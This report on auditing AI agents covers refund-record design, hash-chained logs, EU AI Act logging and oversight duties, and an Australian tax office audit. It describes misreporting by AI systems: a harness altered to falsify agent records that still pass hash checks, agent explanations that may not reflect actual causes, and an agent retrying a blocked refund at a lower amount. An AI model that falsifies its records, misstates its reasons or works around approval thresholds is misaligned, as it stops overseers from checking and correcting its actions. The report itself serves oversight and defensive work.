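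More generally, Nian and colleagues state that a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that no relevant part of the record contains. They say this is not a deep result. It is also slightly too strong, because an auditor who can't confirm compliance without the missing field may still be able to identify a violation. For example, if the record doesn't identify the approver but shows that the approval came after the payment, the retailer broke its rule whoever the approver was.

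It is better to write the rules before choosing the fields. If three of the retailer's ten rules depend on the approver's identity, leaving out that field cuts the decidability rate from 100% to 70%, and the retailer cannot add the field to old records later.

### A complete record of one refund

A record that supports all five parts of the verdict could look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | Auditor's question |
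|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer 4471 reports a broken frame, order 8816 | In what context? |
| Agent and model version | Refund agent 2.3, using the model version of 14 September | What was responsible? |
| Delegating person | Product owner, customer service | Who was responsible? |
| Proposed action and arguments | Refund $1,100 to the card used for order 8816 | What happened? |
| Facts the rules used | Price $1,200, earlier refunds $0 | Did it comply? |
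| Rule version | Refund rules, version 12 | Did it comply? |
| Decision | Hold, then allow after approval | In what context? Did it comply? |
| Approver | Customer service supervisor, staff number 208, for this amount and order only | Did it comply? Who was responsible? |
| What the approver saw | Copy of the screen, with the amount, order number and agent's explanation | Who was responsible? |
| Outcome | Payment system confirms $1,100 paid, reference 55902 | What happened? |
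| Time | Proposed 14:29:40, approved 14:31:06, paid 14:31:09 | In what context? Did it comply? |
| Hash and signature | Fingerprint of this entry and the one before, signed by the policy engine | Can the auditor trust the evidence? |

The delegating person is the product owner because the agent issues refunds on that person's authority. The customer requested the refund but could not authorise it.

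The copy of the screen protects the supervisor if the agent's explanation was wrong, because an auditor can see that the supervisor approved a misleading request and is less likely to treat them as a moral crumple zone. But the copy cannot show what the supervisor understood. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say an auditor can never know this.

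They also explain why an approval should name the exact action. In their invented case, a firm states that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat. The firm's policy requires a separate system to hold an approval for that recipient and file, but the system has none. The click shows only that someone confirmed something, so the email breaks the policy even if the user means to send it.

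One such email is enough to contradict the firm's statement if the approval system's log is complete. Supporting the statement takes far more work, because the auditor must match every external email to an approval. The same would be true for the retailer if it told its board that a supervisor approves every refund above $1,000.

Standards for these records are still in draft. A draft on agents' identities from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lists seven minimum items for an audit, including the agent, the person it acts for, the action and the time. Zhao and colleagues point out that the list omits details such as an email's recipient. A refund record that met only this minimum could leave out the amount, and an auditor then couldn't tell from it whether the agent had followed the $1,000 rule. Another IETF draft, *Agent Use of Delegation and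 Interaction Traceability*, is meant to link a user's intent to the resulting action when several organisations' systems are involved. A more general international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, has reached its final draft.

### Hashes, signatures and missing entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. Changing even one character of the data changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes $1,100 to $900 in an old entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry.

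Nian and colleagues use four levels of integrity:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1:** the log only accepts additions, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no fingerprints link them.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures let an outsider verify entries without relying on the system that wrote them.

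A person who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain by changing an entry and recalculating every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes an authorisation system that runs on a separate machine from the agent, notes that an auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with a copy of its latest hash kept elsewhere. Signatures give weaker protection if the organisation under audit also holds the signing key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an organisation's own append-only log still requires outsiders to trust the organisation. The retailer could send the latest hash to its outside auditor every evening, which costs almost nothing. It should start early, because signing an old log does not show whether anyone changed it before it was signed.

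None of this reveals an entry that the system never wrote. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the harness, the program that runs an agent's tools and usually writes its record. They made one harness falsify its record in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14, and its hash chain verified all 28 records.

Harnesses also omit events from their records without any sabotage. When SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, rejected a reply from the model, for example because it contained several tool calls, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software, and each record looked complete.

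Reading a record more carefully is a poor way to tell whether it has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered single passages in 115 records, one AI examiner detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the changes.

The researchers got much better results when they also kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model and automatically compared it with the first record. In the strictest test, whose rules they fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. Under an IETF draft on agents' execution records, an independent party would hold such evidence.

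The retailer already has a second record in its payment provider's statements. An auditor can look for payments with no matching entry in the agent's record, and for entries with no matching payment. For large refunds, this comparison is probably more useful than moving from Level 2 to Level 3.

### The scan of six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues use a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands, to show how far agents are from these conditions. The scanner, which Zhang, Nian and Zhao present in *Agent Audit* (2026), reads an agent's code and settings without running it. It reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it.

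Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible, but security is only a proxy for auditability. An agent could keep an excellent record of every refund, or no record at all, whether or not it is secure.

The number of findings is also an unreliable measure of security. The scanner put only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, it produced 680 findings and classified 615 as probable false alarms. Most of those arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its plugins, so the six projects may well have a lower false-alarm rate. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing method, adds that problems found in code may never arise when the agent runs.

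*Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It examined 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but it was written by the same software, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements, citing the relevant lines of code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. No person checked the judgements on this property. Like the scan, the study covers only what the frameworks provide by default, and a company may add its own records.

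### Recovering responsibility when the log is gone

An agent's text often remains after its log is gone. For example, someone may copy an agent's paragraph into a report without any record of which agent wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could still identify the agent.

The method gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. Readers do not notice the shift, but an auditor who holds the keys can calculate which agent's pattern best fits each stretch of text and where one agent takes over from another. In conversations between four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, compared with 19% to 32% for language models that only read the text. Older watermarking techniques that the researchers adapted to the task are the fairest comparison, and they reached 74%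 to 84%.

A second experiment, closer to an audit, used transcripts of failed tasks in which people had marked which agent was at fault. With names intact, three ways of analysing the transcripts identified that agent 33% to 54% of the time. After the researchers removed the names and used the hidden patterns to restore them, the analyses were right 22% to 24% of the time. Without the patterns, they were right 0% to 4% of the time, but a transcript without names gives an analyst almost no way to name the agent. If four agents had taken part, guessing from a list of their names would be right 25% of the time.

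An organisation could not discipline anyone or settle a claim on evidence this weak. The method also works only if the organisation built it in beforehand and the agents cooperate, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the pattern. Even at its best, it can show only who wrote some text, not whether a refund went out or which rules applied, so the retailer would gain more from a backup of its log.

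### Certificates for actions and proofs of execution

Two companies have proposed standard packages for this evidence. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a certificate for each important action, and Wang's company, Ond Holdings, has implemented it. The software checks whether the action may go ahead, opens the certificate, records what the agent assumed, obtains any approval and adds the outcome. The certificate lists who requested the action, who owns the policy, who runs the system, who had final authority and who approved.

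The certificate also shows whether the approval could have stopped the action. An ordinary log might contain the word "approved" even if the software only reported the action afterwards. Blocked actions get a certificate too, so the supervisor's refusal of the $1,100 refund would stay on file when the agent tried again with $990.

Wang tested the system on 24 scenarios, each in four types of agent software. It chose the intended treatment in all 96 cases, while fixed rules did so in 58%. But Wang has not published the scenarios or the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how much the perfect score depends on a test that suited the system. The more useful result is that the certificates contained only about 52% of the confirmations they should have received from the underlying software, because some of that software reports little or reports late. A certificate can therefore have every heading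 filled in and still lack much of its supporting evidence.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, certify a whole task instead of a single action. Their company is called AlphaBitCore. A "contract" sets out in advance what the agent may do, and after the task a program checks five things:

- The agent had valid authority when it started.
- A separate gateway allowed each action, and the action stayed within what the gateway allowed.
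- Nothing happened as a result of a refused action.
- The hashes and signatures in the history are intact.
- The saved inputs and settings match the fingerprints in the record, so that someone can replay the task.

The agent gets its certificate only if all five checks succeed. The design also guards against missing entries by giving only one component the credentials to change anything and requiring it to get a sealed receipt from the recorder before it acts. At the retailer, this component would not pay a refund until the refund had been recorded. The guarantee fails if someone else obtains the credentials.

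Like Yuan and colleagues with Aegis, Rhodes and Kang found a negligible added delay, about 2.7 milliseconds per task. Their program rejected every record they had tampered with and every attempt to bypass the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each kind of attack. They acknowledge that this result follows from how the checks work. They ran everything on one machine and did not test attacks that used a stolen key.

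A valid certificate shows that the agent kept to its contract, but the contract itself may be unwise. If an executive mistakenly set the limit for unreviewed refunds at $100,000, a disastrous refund under that limit could still receive a valid certificate.

Wang's certificate is better for finding the people who have to answer, while Rhodes and Kang's approach protects better against missing entries. It suits a retailer that controls its own payment system. A retailer that rents an agent may have to accept a certificate like Wang's, which at least shows how weak the supplier's evidence is.

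### Storage, personal data and retention

Storage is rarely a good reason to keep poor records. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the record of a typical task with eight events takes up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, so 10,000 tasks a day come to about 330 megabytes a month. Saving the documents and messages that the agent read could add ten to a hundred times as much, or up to roughly 33 gigabytes a month, which would fit on a laptop.

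The contents are a bigger problem because a refund record may include a customer's complaint, photographs of their home and details of how fast a supervisor works. Under European data protection law, organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not explain how to resolve it.

Encryption helps with part of this problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts its contents by default and lets the operator disclose one event without revealing the others. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents once the retention period ends but keeps each entry's hash and decision. An auditor can still verify the hash chain and see, for example, that the engine allowed a refund at a certain time.

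Erasure can also recreate the missing-field problem. If the retailer deletes the approver's identity after a year, nobody can check older refunds against the approval rule. It could delete the complaint and photographs early, and keep the amount, rule version and approver's staff number for longer. The remaining hashes can also reveal deleted data, because someone can recover a phone number from its plain hash by hashing every possible number until one matches.

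How long to keep the rest depends on how late a dispute can arise, and for some AI systems the law sets a minimum. A company that keeps everything makes any data breach worse and may have to search years of records for a lawsuit.

### Records that help the other side

A company's lawyers may object that a detailed record helps anyone who sues, since the other side in an American civil case can usually demand relevant documents. The company would struggle to explain a log showing that a supervisor approved 400 refunds in an hour. In Knight's case, the SEC counted 97 unread error emails against the company.

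The objection has some merit, but recording less would not remove the evidence of the refund, because the customer has the messages and the bank has a record of the payment. Without a good record of its own conduct, the company could not show that a supervisor had refused a request or that a supplier had changed the model. The SEC also criticised Knight for documenting its reviews in too little detail. Deleting records once a lawsuit is likely is worse than not keeping them, because courts can penalise the deletion.

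If auditors and courts attach no consequences to a verdict that gaps in the log make undecidable, a company with something to hide does better with a poor log than with a good one. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether missing entries should ever count as a violation, but they advise auditors to report a lost log as a failure separate from the verdict on the agent. That is a sensible minimum, since it penalises the gap without assuming what the missing entries contained. A board could go further and make the executive in charge of the agent explain every large refund on which an auditor cannot reach a verdict.

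### What an agent's explanation is worth

The record should keep the agent's one-sentence explanation because the supervisor relied on it, but the explanation is much weaker evidence of why the agent proposed the refund. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches what led to the action.

Readers easily give such statements too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked AI examiners which of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words, and the examiners overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. When asked only what had happened in a run, one examiner repeated the sentence the harness had invented as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

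Other parts of the record can sometimes disprove an explanation. If the agent wrote that a photograph showed a broken frame, but the log of its steps shows that it never opened the photograph, the explanation is false. An explanation that is consistent with the steps may still leave out the real cause. An auditor who suspects that angry customers get larger refunds could run the saved inputs many times, both with the original complaint and with one rewritten in a neutral tone, and compare the amounts. This requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

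## The EU AI Act's duties to log, oversee and stop

The retailer has so far decided for itself what to record about its refund agent. The European Union's 2024 AI Act takes part of that decision away from companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems. They will have to keep logs, give people the means to oversee the system, and stop using it if it seems to endanger people's safety or rights. The Act divides these duties between the provider and the deployer, which can leave gaps between one company's duties and the other's.

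### High-risk systems and the new dates

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because of its use. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Only certain uses within each area count, such as ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness.

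The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying refunds, writing ordinary business software or trading shares. An agent doing this work can therefore lose a company a great deal of money without being subject to the high-risk rules.

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of a product. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not set up their supervisory authorities. The new dates formally cover the rules on classifying, building and using high-risk systems. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for it. This makes sense because the rules that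 define high-risk systems do not apply any earlier.

The rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives a provider a reason to release a hiring tool in November 2027 rather than January 2028, and to describe every later update as minor. Hosted tools change often, so the exemption may not last long. Someone will still have to decide whether replacing a hiring tool's language model counts as a significant change.

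### What the provider must build and report

*Article 12*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 does not specify which events those are.

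It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. For these systems the log must include at least:

- the date and time when each use began and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data, such as an image of a face, that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item supports a rule in Article 14 that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An auditor could tell from the log whether two people took part, but not whether they decided separately, unless it also recorded when each decided and what they concluded.

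The Act has no such list for a hiring tool. If a provider logged every applicant's score but not which recruiter saw it, it would be unclear from Article 12 whether that was enough. The Act also has no rule as explicit as UNECE's for self-driving cars, under which the system cannot start unless its recorder works.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect, except for biometric matches, nor does it require automatic checks like those US law requires of brokers. EU data protection law separately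 restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. Most of the Act's high-risk rules therefore concern runtime monitoring and the ability to intervene, and runtime enforcement is largely optional.

Article 17 requires a provider to have a written quality management system, with procedures for matters such as testing, data, monitoring and incident reports. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A provider could satisfy this requirement with job titles and a clear division of work. The requirement is weaker than the British power to make self-driving car companies nominate an individual, who can face prosecution over false safety information.

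After sale, the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 19) and report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73). It must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs, including data from deployers, under a written monitoring plan (Article 72). The amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first rules apply.

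Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker (2025), providers must report most incidents within 15 days, a death within ten days and a serious disruption of infrastructure within two. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system and a way to make providers accountable.

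### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law.

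Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer instead.

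Telling the provider first makes sense when a fault may affect many customers, because usually only the provider can fix it for all of them. The risk is that a provider with something to lose learns of the fault before the regulator does. Article 26 limits that risk by requiring the deployer to contact the authorities as well, so a report does not depend on the provider's goodwill.

### An employer with a hosted hiring tool

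Suppose the retailer also has shops in Europe and rents a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool runs on the provider's servers and uses another company's language model. Two thousand people apply for shop jobs, and the tool puts 200 forward for interview. A recruiter notices that few of the 200 are over 50. The tool selected 12 of the 600 applicants over 50 (2%) and 188 of the 1,400 younger applicants (about 13%).

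These figures give the retailer good reason to think that the tool may threaten a fundamental right, so it should suspend the tool and inform the provider and the authority. It does not have to wait for proof of discrimination, which the figures don't provide because the groups may differ in experience or availability. If the retailer then finds that the tool led it to discriminate unlawfully, it probably has a serious incident and must follow the stricter order. The provider would have to investigate, and to report as soon as it established a probable link between the tool and the discrimination, within 15 days at most.

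A rejected applicant also has rights. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and under Article 86 a person whom the decision seriously affects can ask it to explain the tool's role. To answer, the retailer needs records that it may not have:

| Record | Who holds it | Who must keep it under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and rankings on the provider's servers | Provider | Provider, for at least six months |
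| Copies of the tool's logs that the retailer downloads | Retailer | Retailer, for at least six months |
| The language model's own request logs | Model supplier | Unclear, because neither provider nor retailer controls them |
| A recruiter's reasons for rejecting someone, typed into separate software | Retailer | Nobody under the logging rules, because the tool did not generate them |

Both retention duties depend on the phrase "under their control", which the Act does not define. The retailer might be able to read the tool's log in a browser but not export it or prevent its deletion. It could reasonably argue that it does not control this log, in which case the provider must keep it. But the provider may delete it after six months, and the retailer may lose access sooner if it ends the contract. If the tool sends each application to the model supplier, only the supplier may have details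 of what the model received and which version answered.

The 2026 amendment partly addresses the supplier problem. It requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and those who break this rule can be fined. The rule doesn't mention logs, so a careful provider would add them to the agreement. No matching rule covers the contract between the provider and the retailer, so the retailer should negotiate a right to export the logs before it starts using the tool, while it can still choose another provider.

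The retailer may also miss the pattern unless it looks for it. Article 26 ties monitoring to the provider's instructions, which may not mention comparing age groups. The amendment allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias, but does not oblige them to check for bias. In the example, the retailer discovered the problem because one recruiter noticed it.

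The two companies may also have different regulators. If the provider had built the tool on its own language model, it would generally answer to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and report incidents there. The retailer would still answer to a national authority. The amendment requires the two regulators to cooperate, but an investigator in this example would have to collect the tool's history from one company and the recruiters' decisions from the other.

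### When the deployer becomes the provider

The retailer would have far more duties if a manager skipped the hiring tool and asked a general-purpose AI assistant to rank the applications. Under Article 25, a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The retailer would then need its own technical documentation, logging, quality management system and incident reports for a product it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

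The assistant's original provider must help with documentation, known failures and access for testing. The amendment lets the provider avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably do so, since it only takes adding one sentence to the terms of use. That is fair to a supplier that never meant its product for hiring, but it leaves the retailer with duties it probably cannot carry out. In practice, the retailer needs to stop the manager from using the assistant for hiring, perhaps with a policy engine that blocks an agent from opening job applications.

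Such uses are easy to miss. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the consultant Sharma describes asking organisations to name every AI system they use. They list the obvious three or four, and then the personnel team mentions a screening tool it is trying out. Sharma draws on about a dozen organisations and sells help with compliance, so we cannot tell from this account how common the problem is.

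### Standards for logging and quality management

Technical standards are supposed to spell out the Act's brief duties in more detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, provided the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow one has to show compliance some other way.

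According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was available:

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers | Published in July 2026, harmonised in October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
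| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging for AI systems generally | Final draft |

EN 18286 supports Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the two European standards bodies responsible for it, explains that it applies to providers in any sector. It therefore won't tell the retailer how to organise its own overseers. (ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, is a separate document.)

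Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international logging standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the Act and can give companies the legal presumption. If CEN-CENELEC publishes the European standard on the planned date given in its entry for the draft, *prEN 18229-1*, providers will have about six months to adapt before the first rules apply. Given the missed deadlines, they would be unwise to count on having that long.

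VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the drafts as of December 2025. The international draft called for log entries during normal operation, when automatic monitoring detected something, and when a person intervened. The entries would cover errors, failed attempts, escalations, times and the components involved, and would identify users "where privacy permits". The draft included a sample data structure but did not require a particular structure.

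That would make logs much better than the text of Article 12 requires. But if a provider leaves out user identities for privacy reasons, an auditor may be unable to tell which recruiter rejected an applicant. The refund rule was undecidable because the same field was missing. Logging a staff number and storing the name separately would usually protect the recruiter well enough and still let an auditor identify them.

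It matters who writes the standards because they will determine much of what Article 12 means in practice. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Roles inside a company that makes general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside the hiring tool. The most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have extra duties. Their makers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, to show how they comply. Its chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for these risks in much more detail than Article 17 does:

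| Responsibility | What it involves | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work and checking it | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
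| Assurance | Reporting to the board or another independent body on whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This resembles the Three Lines Model. The executive who monitors the risks cannot also be in charge of research or products, because they would then have to delay their own launch if the tests went badly. The executives who create the risk still own it, so they can't treat safety as another department's problem. The Code also commits companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

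Following this arrangement is enough to meet that part of the Code, but a company may divide the work differently, and small companies can use a simpler version. The Code describes posts and bodies, and the public may never learn who serves in them. Assurance could also become a formality if the auditor relies on the risk executive's own tests, much as Knight's eight senior employees all relied on the same reviews.

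European Parliament Research points out that signing the Code does not bring the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. According to the amendment's preamble, providers should still be able to rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. A signatory that departs from its own division of duties would at least have to explain this to the AI Office.

Incident deadlines for these models resemble those in Article 73, with an added five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

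None of this would help the retailer much with its rejected applicants, because the Code concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. A model company could run its risk committee perfectly, and a hiring tool built on its model could still rank older applicants unfairly. The tool's provider and the retailer would be mainly responsible for that.

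### Objections to the duties

Article 12 is vague partly on purpose. It covers exam software, medical devices and credit scoring, and a fixed list long enough for all of them would burden most of them with irrelevant entries. The biometric list shows that lawmakers could be specific when they had one kind of system in mind. They could have done the same for hiring, at least by requiring logs to record the software version and who acted on a score. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, and those guidelines could recommend such fields without another change in the law.

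Six months is a short time to keep evidence of a hiring decision. In Ireland, for example, a rejected applicant normally has six months to complain of discrimination, or up to 12 with good reason. If the tool scores an application in January and the retailer rejects it in March, the applicant can usually complain until September, but a provider that deletes logs after six months would have deleted the score in July. The 39-month retention period that Britain's Law Commissions recommended for self-driving cars would avoid this problem.

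Six months is only a minimum. Companies must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for hiring should arguably be longer than the time allowed for complaints. Data protection law limits how long personal data can be kept, but the retailer could delete CVs early and keep the scores for longer, as with its refund records. But until a regulator or court decides what "appropriate" means, many companies will probably choose six months because it is the only number in the text.

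The Act may create overseers who have little real power. Article 26 requires deployers to give them authority but does not specify whether this means authority to suspend the tool or only to overrule one ranking. Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources, and the Act sets no minimum time for oversight. The retailer's overseer would need about 67 hours to spend two minutes on each of the 2,000 applications. The amendment has also softened the general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level, although overseers must still be competent.

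Still, the duty to provide authority and support gives overseers some protection against becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the retailer blames its overseer, a regulator can ask what training, time and powers that person had. Sharma advises deployers to keep evidence of the named reviewer, what the reviewer may decide, when they should intervene and where they can escalate a problem. This evidence would help the overseer as much as the retailer. It would be more useful if it also named the executive who chose the tool, because Article 17's accountability framework applies only to providers. The retailer can comply with Article 26 without deciding which executive answers for the decision to use the tool.

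Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are already excessive and that the amendment mostly bought time. The delay is the largest change for most companies, but the amendment also extends or adds some relief for smaller providers, including simpler technical documentation and, for many of them, a simpler quality management system. Smaller companies also face lower maximum fines.

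Small deployers gain less, since Article 26 applies to them in full. Naming a competent overseer and keeping the available logs need not cost much, but monitoring may achieve little. An employer with 30 applicants a year would struggle to distinguish age discrimination from chance. The provider can combine results from all its customers, so it is much better placed to detect discrimination and warn them.

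## Government auditors examine AI programmes in Australia, Ontario and the United States

The EU's main duties do not apply until December 2027, so regulators cannot yet check how deployers carry them out. Public audit offices have already examined similar arrangements inside government. Auditors publish their conclusions and, unlike the journalists who covered Amazon's outages, can read internal emails, minutes and design documents. Three recent audits concern the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), the provincial government of Ontario and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

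### The Australian tax office's 43 models

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reports to Parliament on how well public bodies do their work. It chose the tax office as the first agency in a new series of audits on AI because the office uses technology so extensively. The auditors applied three criteria in ANAO's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025):

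- Does the office have effective governance arrangements for adopting AI?
- Has it established effective arrangements for designing, developing and deploying AI models?
- Is it effectively monitoring, evaluating and reporting on its adoption of AI?

The auditors rated the office "partly effective" on all three and overall. They drew on government policies and on standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 to decide what good arrangements look like.

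The rating is too broad to be very informative. In the same conclusion, the auditors wrote that the office "lacks effective arrangements" for designing, developing, deploying and monitoring its models, and those four activities cover most work with a model. The auditors' evidence is much clearer.

In May 2024 the office had 43 AI models in production, all built in-house. Most help staff judge which taxpayers' claims are likely to be wrong, or how tax agents influence their clients. The office says none makes a fully automated decision, but 13 trigger automatic actions. Seven of those 13 select cases for compliance action, so a model may have selected the return on which a person then decides what the taxpayer owes.

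The best-known finding is that 74% of the models (32 of 43) had no completed data ethics assessment, which is meant to identify risks such as unfair bias before a model goes live. This figure overstates how often the office broke its own rule, because since January 2022 the rule has applied only to new and significantly changed work. Twenty-two of the models were new, and 12 of those had no assessment. The office accepted that two of the older models had changed significantly, and neither had an assessment. By the office's interpretation, 58% of the models that needed an assessment (14 of 24) did not have one. ANAO thought this interpretation was too narrow, because the office's guidance treats changes to the data or the model as significant.

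The auditors also describe how one assessment stalled. The office uses a group of models to check claims for work-related expenses, and it had included parts of them in a trial of an extra ethics assessment for models. Its data ethics team asked the data scientists for an update on this model assessment in December 2023 and again in February 2024, but got no reply. Both teams belonged to the same division, Smarter Data. The data scientists could ignore the requests because the ethics team could only advise, not hold up a model. A panel for ethical questions that staff could not settle had existed since 2021, but by April 2024 nobody had convened it. The office completed the separate data ethics assessment for these models in December 2024, during the audit and more than three years after the main model went live. It expected to finish the model assessment in early 2025.

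A simple check in the deployment software could prevent such delays by blocking any new or changed model without completed assessments. Data scientists would then need the ethics team's attention, instead of the ethics team needing theirs.

In November 2024 the office named its Chief Data Officer as the official accountable for carrying out the government's AI policy. The same person heads Smarter Data, which builds the models and owns the ethics framework. Outsiders know whom to question, but in terms of the Three Lines Model, one executive is in charge of both the people who create the risk and the people who are supposed to challenge them.

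### Sign-offs and a lost warning

ANAO looked more closely at 14 models the office deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. The office produced 33 design documents for them, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had approved 15 of these. Yet staff had signed quality checklists stating that all 33 were "reviewed and accepted" before the models went live. The office said that it finalises these documents when it delivers a model and may record updates elsewhere.

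The auditors compared the checklists with the documents themselves and found that a signature on the checklist was poor evidence of approval. The checklists alone would have suggested that the control worked every time. The auditors also saw cases in which staff changed a model's code and then reviewed their own changes.

There was no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of the 14 models. The office had developed technical measures for only one. It said such measures were difficult to develop for ten others, because these models look for patterns in data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. All 14 had been in production for less than a year, which partly excuses the office for not having evaluated their results. It is a weaker excuse for not monitoring them, because a faulty model can select the wrong taxpayers from its first day.

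The office did measure the results of some older models, but its figures are hard to interpret. When staff reviewed cases that two of the expense models had selected, they adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% and 99.60% of the cases they closed. The office's regular reports don't compare these rates with the rates from before it used the models. If staff choosing cases by the old method had adjusted claims in 97% of them, the models would have added little. The rates also leave out wrong claims that the models failed to select.

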